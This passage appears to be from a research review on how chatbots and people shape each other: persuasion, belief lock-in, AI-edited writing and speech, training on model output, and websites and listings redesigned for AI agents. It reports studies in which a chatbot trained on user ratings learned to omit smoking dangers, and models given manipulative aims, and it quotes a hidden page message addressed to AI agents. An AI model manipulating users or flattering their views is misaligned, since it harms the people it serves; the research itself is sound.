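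Another test comes closer to Russell's mechanism. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. After training, the chatbot left out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. The training rewarded this change in users because it made their later approval easier to get. However, the researchers wrote this rating pattern into the simulation and describe it as unrealistic.

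Ordinary safety measures did not reliably prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced it only slightly, but improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn to influence users when its training gives it an incentive to. They did not measure any effect on real people, or whether the simulated users became more predictable.

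Conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions, at least briefly. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people rated their beliefs before and after talking to a version of GPT-4o with a manipulative aim. Their ratings moved by an average of about 16 points on the study's scale, counting movement in either direction, and a smaller test with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same result. The standardised effects were small, at about 0.15 and 0.17. Both models are now old. The study recorded beliefs straight after the conversation, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

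Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that writing with a language model's help can also shift people's views. A chatbot may instead adapt to the user's views. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of conversations in which each side can influence the other, warns that chatbots which agree too readily could leave people hearing only their own opinions. A chatbot that adapts like this would predict its user better even if the user's opinions never changed, so agreement at the end of a conversation isn't by itself evidence that the user conformed.

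### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots could also affect whole populations if they learn opinions from people and then teach those opinions back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could reduce the variety of people's beliefs and eventually entrench false ones. A population that came to agree with its chatbot would be easy for the chatbot to predict, even if both were wrong.

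Their mathematical model has *n* users and one chatbot, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps making independent observations, tells the chatbot what they currently believe, and hears back a combination of everyone's beliefs. The chatbot gives each user's report a weight λ<sub>1</sub>, and each user gives the chatbot's answer a weight λ<sub>2</sub>. Everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence, although part of it is their own opinion coming back. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

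*n*λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product of the three is 4. One unit of evidence from one user reaches the chatbot as 0.2 units and returns to each of the 100 users as 0.04, for a total of 4 units, which becomes 16 after another round trip. Early observations, including their random errors, soon outweigh everything the users observe later. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the repeated evidence shrinks with each round trip and the group finds the truth.

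Even millions of users may not be enough to meet the condition, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each voice less weight as a group gets larger. In the model, nobody realises they are hearing their own views again. The model also leaves out fact-checking and chatbots that learn from something other than their users, either of which would work against lock-in.

In a simulation of the same loop, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people who repeatedly consulted an "authority". The same model played the authority, which summarised the group's views. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. It is doubtful that real people would do the same. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people in Britain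 who had read Reddit comments and updated their opinions. None of the models reproduced the people's initial positions or updated realistically from positions it had generated itself. Qiu and colleagues took the starting opinions for their simulation from real Reddit posts, which partly answers this objection, but after the first round the simulated people were revising statements that a model had written.

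Qiu and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on real conversations. They used 12 months of WildChat, a public collection of chats from a free website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. The data covered about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and broad subjects near the trunk. Their measure of variety depends on how much of the tree two randomly chosen concepts span. It ranges from 0, if the concepts are always identical, to 1, if they are always unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair came from the same cluster of a thousand.

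The variety of concepts to do with morality, politics or religion fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches to a new model version that had enough data. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, which compared each person with themselves, also suggested less variety after updates. But only two of its six versions were statistically significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07).

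A sudden turn at an update is hard to explain by gradual changes in the world. But it doesn't show that the model was returning users' own beliefs to them, because a new version can differ in many ways, such as which questions it refuses or which tasks it does well. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why variety fell and call their evidence preliminary. They suggest randomised trials, which chatbot companies could run most easily. They measured variety in what people wrote about, but did not check whether a fixed model could predict the messages any better.

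### Do chatbot users settle into predictable habits?

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) comes closer to measuring predictability. The researchers followed 7,955 people through 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that people's ways of phrasing requests formed early and then stabilised. Users explored less than their freedom to type anything would suggest. These stable patterns should make their next request easier to predict. But people form habits with most tools, and the study had no comparison group to show whether the chatbot's replies caused these ones.

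*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found similar stability in Microsoft's records of a more typical group, about 12,000 people who used Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The complexity of a person's messages rose by only 6 to 10% over time, and people moved from exploring towards repeating familiar uses. Those who would become heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. If chatbots were steadily reshaping how each person used them, the changes should have been larger, although the study tracked tasks and message length, not beliefs.

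Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users much more than ordinary ones, and that many of its conversations looked like automated requests. Qiu and colleagues had removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated, but removing them doesn't make the remaining users typical. WildChat also identifies people only by a coded IP address. Several people may share an address, and one person's address may change, so it is hard to tell a change in someone's habits from a change in who is typing.

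The same problem affects any trend in the average message. The behaviour of Copilot users as a whole changed about three times as much as that of individual users, mainly because newcomers differed from earlier users. Messages to a chatbot could therefore become easier to predict even if no user had changed, just as a Kenyan lender's default rate can fall because less reliable borrowers leave.

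## How chatbots change writing, speech and later training data

Chatbots also affect the text that people write for each other. For example, someone has a chatbot draft or edit a report and then publishes it. Readers may pick up some of its wording. Developers collect the report with other web text to train and test their next model. This loop could make human writing easier for models to predict.

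Researchers have measured some of these steps. Models clearly change the text they edit, a good deal of published science shows signs of their editing, and people repeat a chatbot's words soon after talking to it. Researchers know much less about whether people's unassisted writing has become easier to predict.

Published text can look different because people have copied a model's habits or because they are pasting its output. The distinction matters because people who copy its habits have changed how they write, while those who paste may write as before when the chatbot is switched off. Pasting is like a change in the records in the lending example, where the error rate could fall because borrowers changed or because only the records did.

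### What happens to text when a model edits it

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, and the other 45 wrote without one. Twenty-eight of the 55 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to let the chatbot generate any of it. The rest relied heavily on the chatbot.

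Heavy users' essays were 69% more likely to stay neutral than those of people without a chatbot. This increase is relative, so if 30 in every 100 essays written without a chatbot were neutral, about 51 in every 100 by heavy users would be. Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with the results as people who wrote without a chatbot. Light users' essays resembled those written without one.

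Access to the chatbot was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, in which case some of those essays would have been neutral even without the chatbot.

A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, towards a kind of essay that none of the students had written.

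Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. In general revisions, the models used more positive and more negative words. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the sentence no longer made sense. The expert's comments had invited some changes of content, but emotional language shifted even more when the models didn't see the comments.

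To study text in actual use, Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. A commercial detector had classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as written by a model, although the conference forbade this. The researchers chose some 9,000 papers that had one review of each kind. The model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human-written ones. The difference is 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract describes it as "a full point". Human reviewers were more likely to comment on how clearly a paper was written, while models were more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce its results.

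Each pair of reviews is about the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain why the two kinds of review differ. But reviewers who use a model to write their reviews may be more lenient to begin with, and the detector makes some mistakes. The comparison doesn't show what the same reviewer would have written unaided.

Newer models have similar effects. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and tracked 13 features of style. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. For example, contractions fell by 31% on average and words became 8.5% longer. Asking a model to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third. Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but for fewer than 2% of the other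 two models' rewrites. Random guessing would match 0.3% correctly.

### How much scientific writing models have touched

Researchers usually estimate the spread of AI-assisted writing from words that models overuse. In journals published by MDPI, the share of abstracts containing "underscore" rose from 0.1% in 2021 to 2.5% in 2025, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). If the share would have stayed at 0.1% without models, they must have influenced at least 2.4% of abstracts in 2025. Counting abstracts that contain any of several such words raises this minimum. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains this reasoning, which comes from Kobak and colleagues. Their own minimum for 2024 was 13.5%.

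A more recent estimate is about twice as high. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies the method to abstracts in that field and estimates that models influenced 15.3% of them in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. These figures could be too low, because an edited abstract may contain none of the chosen words. They could also be too high, because the researchers chose the words that best separated 2025 from 2022, which tends to exaggerate the difference. The method also counts authors who picked up "enhance" from other people's papers as if they had pasted it from a model's output.

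Ordinary language change is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because the shift in vocabulary varies with how early a field adopted chatbots, and the affected words change as the models do. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that the shift was largest in computer science, whose researchers took up these tools early, and almost absent in mathematics. "Delve", which early versions of ChatGPT overused, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and then dropped sharply. *Beyond Via* (2026) shows that newer models such as GPT-5 often put "via" and "beyond" in titles, and that real titles began to contain these words more often than expected only from 2025.

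Bekkerman and colleagues nevertheless consider the overall effect small. Of 14,484 common words they tested, 796 surged after 2022, 71 rose and then fell, and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". They call this negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in the papers. That comparison understates the effect, since most of those words are extremely rare, and the affected words make up about 7% of the ones tested. But they also found no significant break in 2022 in how varied the papers' vocabulary was.

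Other features did change. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that abstracts became harder to read after 2022, mainly because their words got longer. This fits van Nuenen's finding that models increase word length. In AI research abstracts, the reading level rose by about half a school grade a year on top of the earlier trend. Outside science, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words typical of chatbot output became more common in news writing in most of the languages studied, while comparable words did not.

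### Whether writers are becoming more alike

Van Nuenen's rewrites were more like each other in style than the originals were, even though their vocabulary was more varied. They scored 53% higher on MTLD, a measure of how little a text repeats its words.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) studied 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. It found that MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety, had risen by 18.9%, and concluded that this contradicts the claim that language models reduce linguistic diversity. But MTLD should also have risen if many authors had let models edit their papers. The number of four-word phrases that papers share is a better guide to whether they are becoming alike. It was about a tenth higher in 2021–2025 than in the decade before, though the later period began before ChatGPT's release. Professional news writing seems to have kept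 its variety better. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that the variety of grammar and vocabulary in English news stayed stable, while newer models' text became less varied.

If everyone moves towards one style, the people who started furthest from it have to change most. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this with 60 Indian and 58 American participants in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). Each participant wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants from each country, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. It often suggested pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

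When given AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, both in what they mentioned and in how they described their own food and festivals. Suggestions supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays, compared with 42% in the Americans', and the Indian participants more often had to edit the suggestions they accepted. Since about half the text came from the model, much of the similarity was probably in the suggested text itself. The experiment didn't ask anyone to write again without suggestions, so it can't show whether the participants' own style had changed.

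Published papers show a much smaller shift. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted papers from outside the United States became more similar to American ones than comparable unassisted papers did, but only by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. Scientific English was already fairly uniform, so it had less variety to lose. Users can also partly prevent the loss. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026), models rewriting varieties of English from around the world erased about 10% of the expressions that marked a writer's culture, and an instruction to preserve those expressions reduced the loss by 29%.

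### Chatbot words in conversation

Nobody can paste text into an unscripted conversation, so speech is a better place than writing to look for people picking up chatbots' words. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. They searched for words that chatbots are known to use unusually often. The 20 that occurred became about 23% more common as a group, while 87 synonyms hardly changed.

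The synonyms are an imperfect guide to ordinary change, such as a general drift towards formal speech. If chatbots lead people to say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" becomes rarer and the contrast exaggerates the effect. Use of the words chatbots favour may also have been rising already. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that "align", one of the five words with a statistically significant rise, may have spread because people were talking about AI alignment. Equal numbers of episodes also don't contain equal numbers of words. Lex Fridman's podcast grew from about 21% of the words in the sample to 31%, so some of the increase in the favoured words could reflect how its guests talk.

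Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues used a much larger sample and a better comparison in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended to April 2026). They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech and used it to select 824,634 podcast episodes. For each word they studied, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose use had risen and fallen in step with it before ChatGPT's release. They excluded close synonyms and words that ChatGPT favours or avoids. The mix shows roughly how common the word would have been if the old pattern had continued.

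In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22 to 63%). It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts and fell slightly in sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as though ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates and found no comparable rise, which makes a long-running trend an unlikely cause.

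This method can't rule out that another event around the same time affected the same words. The researchers also don't know which speakers used ChatGPT. Some may have picked up "delve" from articles that other people had pasted together from its output, which would still be an indirect influence of the model. The classifier used to filter out scripted speech is only about 90% accurate, so some scripted speech remains.

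The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one randomly chosen word from a pair, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. This is good evidence that people copy a chatbot's words without meaning to, though the experiment tested the effect only over minutes.

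People also echo each other's words. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to measure how much more likely a word or type of word was to appear in a reply when the previous message contained it. Users echoed ChatGPT about as much as people echoed each other in two collections of human conversations. ChatGPT echoed its users more, about twice as much for small grammatical words such as pronouns and three times as much for common nouns.

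A chatbot adapts to each user separately, and only for that conversation, but its habits influence all its users in the same direction. A weak influence on each user could therefore change a language, even if models conform to people more than people conform to models.

People can also start to avoid words that chatbots favor. Speakers at first followed the model in using "delve" more, but by the last six months of the recordings its use was 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common.

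### How much is copying and how much is pasting

Most of the change in scientific writing is probably text pasted from chatbots or edited with them, judging from a rough comparison with speech. The change in how people talk seems smaller and less stable. "Underscore" became about 30 times as common in MDPI abstracts, but in science and technology podcasts it fell relative to its control. Plain words like "good" also became less common in edited papers, while Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in speech for the words ChatGPT avoids. If authors had absorbed the model's style, both changes should have appeared in their speech too.

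For most written text, nobody can tell from the text alone whether a person learned to write like a model or used the model's output. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that students' reports had moved towards both expert writing and model-written text. The students might have learned from model-written text they read or simply submitted it as their own. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since the paper cites a 2024 survey of over 95,000 American students in which two thirds had used generative AI during the academic year.

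### Training on text that models wrote

Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2024 that models could degrade if developers kept training them on the output of earlier models. They called this "model collapse". One cause is that samples can miss rare content. If a phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each sentence, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from such a sample may never produce the phrase, in which case a successor trained on its output can't learn it either, and these losses add up over generations.

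Later work made this look less inevitable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that the process remains stable if developers add generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it. The training data then still contains phrases that drop out of the generated text.

Hardt treats language models as another case of retraining towards a stable signal, which here is human text. Let *P*<sup>∗</sup> be the probabilities with which people choose the next word in some context, and *P<sub>t</sub>* the current model's probabilities. If a fraction λ of the new training text comes from the current model and the rest from people, the next model has

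*P*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − λ)*P*<sup>∗</sup> + λ*P<sub>t</sub>*.

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between model and people by λ. Suppose people choose "delve" 2% of the time in some context and the first model chooses it 10% of the time. If 80% of each new training set is model-written, the gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6.4 after one round, 5.1 after two and 0.9 after ten. Human text making up a fifth of each training set is therefore enough to bring the model back to human usage.

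The gap can still close if the human share keeps shrinking, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. The gap eventually disappears if the share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter and so on, but half of it remains forever if the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on.

Keeping all the old data slows the correction in this setting, because that data includes text from early models, which had the strongest quirks. If developers add one part human text to four parts generated text each round and never discard anything, the gap eventually shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds as have already passed. Hardt assumes that each model reproduces its training data exactly, so rare phrases never drop out by accident. Without human text, the model in this theory does not change. The result explains how human text corrects a model's habits,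 but it leaves out the sampling errors behind the original fear of collapse.

It also assumes that *P*<sup>∗</sup> stays fixed. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor, because people have begun to adopt models' words. To extend the example, suppose that in each round people move a tenth of the way from their current use of "delve" towards the model's.

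| Round | Model, if people don't change | Model, if people imitate it | People who imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Eventually | 2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

In both cases the final model matches human usage exactly, and a test on new human text would show no error. But when people imitate the model, the match is partly due to a change in the people, who now use the word more than twice as often as before. The tenth is an invented figure, and the history of "delve" suggests that people may start using a word less once they notice it.

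### Whether human text has become easier to predict

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually occur the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>.

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely words. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

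Model-written text is usually easier to predict than human text, even for an old model that didn't write it. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that GPT-2, released in 2019, had an average perplexity of 40.0 on human text and 30.2 on machine text. Van Nuenen also used GPT-2 and found that rewrites by three models were more predictable than the original stories, by 1.18 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 0.44 for Claude and 0.19 for Gemini. Text that people write with a model's help falls between human and machine text in predictability, according to *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), but that study measured each text with the model that had helped write it.

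Pasting alone could therefore make the written record more predictable. If a quarter of new documents were machine-written and the GPT-2 figures applied to them, average perplexity would fall from 40 to between 37 and 38, even if people wrote exactly as before.

To find out whether people themselves have conformed, researchers would need to run one unchanged model on text that people produced without AI help, some from before chatbots and some from after. A fall in perplexity beyond the earlier trend would mean that human language had become easier for that model to predict. No such test appears to have been published. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) measured the perplexity of scientific papers to find surprising research, not to compare writing from before and after chatbots.

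The choice of model would affect the result. GPT-2 was trained before the 2020s, so newer names and topics would raise its perplexity on recent text and could hide a fall caused by style. A chatbot from 2023 would have been trained on more of these names and topics, but its training data may also include the older texts, which would artificially lower its perplexity on them. Researchers would have to use only older texts outside its training data and match the two periods by topic. The podcast transcripts that Yakura and colleagues collected would be a good starting point because they are dated, mostly unscripted, and all made with the same version of the transcription software.

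## Websites and shop listings redesigned for AI agents

Website owners are adapting to AI on purpose. Some now publish files that hardly anyone but a language model will read, so the cause of the change is much easier to identify than with the spread of "delve", a word people may have picked up from chatbots without noticing. It is harder to tell how much the changes help agents and who gains from them.

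### What an ordinary page costs an agent

An agent uses a website by repeatedly taking in the current page, as a screenshot, code or both, and choosing an action such as clicking a button. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) describes four ways this can go wrong. The agent may see only part of the page. It may settle on the right action but choose the wrong button for it. It may choose the right button but fail to click it, or run into a login screen. It may also have all the information it needs and still make a bad decision. Clearer pages help mainly with the first three.

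Small errors add up over the steps of a task. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a nine-step task without a mistake 76% of the time, and a six-step task 83% of the time.

Long pages also use more tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads. Users often pay by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once. Much of an ordinary page's code controls layout and menus, which an agent looking for a fact doesn't need. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, found that plain-text versions of some pages used up to 80% fewer tokens (*Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, Jesus and Morrison, 2026).

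### Pages, files and checkouts made for machines

Most plain-text versions of web pages use Markdown, which marks headings and links with ordinary characters. An agent can ask for Markdown by adding a line to its request, and the site then sends it instead of the code a browser needs. In February 2026, only three of the seven agents Cloudflare tested asked for Markdown by default, so the company gave every page of its technical documentation a second address that always returns Markdown.

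The llms.txt format, proposed in September 2024, gives language models a brief description of a site and links to its important pages. Cloudflare's documentation has more than 5,000 pages, too many for a model to take in as one list, so the company made a separate list for each section. It also left out about 450 pages that mostly linked to other pages. As *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) points out, llms.txt helps an agent read a site but doesn't govern what the agent does there.

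Other files describe tools that an agent can use directly. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside data and software. An airline, for example, could offer flight search through MCP and publish a "server card" that lists the tool, its address and how to sign in. An agent could then send the airline a date and destination without finding and filling in a search form.

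Checkout protocols give agents a standard way to pay. Under one of them, x402, an agent requests a page or service, the site returns its payment terms in a standard format, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) cover shopping more generally.

Cloudflare, which has gone further than most site owners, adapts its pages to existing models and tries to influence what future models learn. Its documentation pages contain a message, hidden from human visitors, that begins "STOP! If you are an AI agent or LLM" and directs the agent to the Markdown version. The company also redirects training crawlers, programs that automatically collect pages for training data, when they reach outdated pages.

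### A score that rates websites

In April 2026 Cloudflare launched the Agent Readiness score, which rates a site by how many of these features it has. It checks whether agents can find and read the site's content, learn the owner's rules and discover any tools the site offers. Checkout protocols are reported but don't count toward the score, and llms.txt is checked only on request. For each failed check, Cloudflare gives the owner instructions to pass to a coding agent, which then makes the change. By contrast, Kenyan lenders told borrowers how to raise their limits, but borrowers had to do the work themselves.

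Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out categories such as ad servers. It updates the results weekly in Cloudflare's *AI Insights*, and LLMBase's *Agent Standards* gives the counts for 12 October 2026:

| Feature | April 2026 | Sites in October 2026 | Estimated share in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file of rules for crawlers | 78% | 90,723 | 78% (assumed) |
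| Declared preferences for AI use | 4% | 2,679 | 2.3% |
| Markdown on request | 3.9% | 3,907 | 3.4% |
| API catalog, a list of a site's software interfaces | fewer than 15 sites, together with MCP server cards | 672 | 0.6% |
| MCP server card | fewer than 15 sites, together with API catalogs | 554 | 0.5% |

LLMBase doesn't give the total number of sites, so the last column assumes that 78% of them still have a robots.txt file, which implies a total of about 116,000. If that assumption is right, Markdown and declared preferences did not spread over the six months, although the set of sites may have changed. The two newest standards went from almost no sites to several hundred each. Cloudflare's score may have contributed to this growth, but the counts can't separate its influence from that of other companies promoting the same standards.

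Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the result. *From ranking to recommended* (Conroy and Galilee) describes a version for Cloudflare customers in which some failed checks link to a Cloudflare feature that fixes the problem. A companion tool asks Claude and GPT likely customer questions and reports how often they mention or cite the site, so that owners can edit their pages and measure again.

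Conroy and Galilee also report that people now make fewer than half of all requests for web pages. But few of the other requests come from agents performing tasks for users. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports 2025 figures from the firm Human Security, in which crawlers gathering training data produced 68% of AI-driven traffic and agents performing tasks in a browser produced less than 2%.

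### Whether the redesign helps agents

Jesus and Morrison report that Cloudflare tested its own documentation by having an agent answer technical questions from it and from other companies' sites. On Cloudflare's site, the agent used 31% fewer tokens and reached the correct answer 66% faster than on the average site not adapted for agents. But the sites differed in subject and size as well as format, and Jesus and Morrison don't say how many sites or questions the test included. Testing the same documentation before and after the redesign would have been more convincing.

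Elnaffar and Rashidi built two versions of one online shop with the same products, prices and stock. The ordinary version kept its product data inside the page's scripts. The agent-ready version also supplied the data in structured files, labelled more of the buttons, and added dates and evidence for product claims. Agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast each attempted five tasks ten times per version, for a total of 300 runs.

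The agents fully completed 49.3% of runs on the ordinary site and 89.3% on the agent-ready one, so a benchmark score can rise a lot without any change in the agent. The average number of steps fell from 9.31 to 6.49. Success at extracting product details rose from 23% to 100%, but success at looking up a shop policy rose only from 73% to 80%, which could be chance.

The redesigned shop also contained extra information, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain. Elnaffar and Rashidi used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little between runs, so ten repeats of a task are much weaker evidence than ten different tasks. All three models are also now old. Grok 4 Fast, which did best on the ordinary shop, gained 30 percentage points, while GPT-4.1, which did worst, gained 54. If that pattern holds, redesigned sites will help better agents less.

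For *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent two automated visitors that openly identified themselves to 555 real merchants' sites in September 2026. Neither visitor could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), including 29% of the retail sites and 43% of the 35 travel sites.

Of the sites that could be checked, 23.7% had an llms.txt file and 6.5% had a UCP profile. Of the 28 UCP profiles, 21 referred to shops on a single hosting platform, so one company's choices probably explain most of that adoption. Twelve sites had an llms.txt file but a home page that neither visitor could read. One llms.txt file contained only placeholder text. Publishing such a file to pass a check would be gaming, because the site would look ready for agents without being any easier for them to use.

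De Valois-Franklin and colleagues then examined 330 online stores. One of their visitors could work out the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18. An agent told to spend no more than $200 can't tell whether a $190 item is within budget if the shop shows the tax only at checkout, and a new file format can't supply a price that the shop hasn't stated. The researchers' automatic rules were probably too strict, since an AI model that rechecked 192 verdicts on costs, delivery and returns agreed with only 62% of them. Their company also has a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

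### What makes an agent choose one product over another

Once AI agents can read a shop, sellers have a reason to find out what the agents prefer. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop with eight types of product, such as toothpaste and washing machines. Each page showed eight competing products in two rows of four, in random order. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

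All three models chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance that an agent would choose a product from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label reduced it slightly.

In another test, the researchers recorded an agent's choices over 200 trials and gave the results to a second model acting for one seller. That model rewrote the seller's product description, under instructions not to invent features, and the agent then shopped through the same 200 layouts again. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was statistically significant in only a quarter of the 24 combinations of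 product type and model, but in those it ranged from 9 to nearly 24 points.

A model update can also suddenly change what works. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a seller who had adapted to the preview would have had to adapt again.

Tests on models from 2026 used different designs but also found that wording matters. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between a neutral description of a tool and a sales-heavy one. GPT-5.4-mini picked the sales-heavy version 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about two thirds of the time. When that version was labeled "sponsored", Claude picked it about a third of the time.

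Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such effects in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sales claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. Six versions of the claims looked equally strong at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

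### When every seller uses an agent

Allouah and colleagues changed one listing at a time, whereas *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let every seller adapt. The sellers offered ten real software tools for retrieving data from Amazon and ten for Instagram. The researchers first ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 facts it returned, such as a price or a follower count. This gave them 360 questions per site and a record of which tools could answer each one.

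The buyers were coding agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose tools from short descriptions alone. An AI agent wrote each description. It had information about what its own tool returned and could see its rivals' descriptions and sales. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often.

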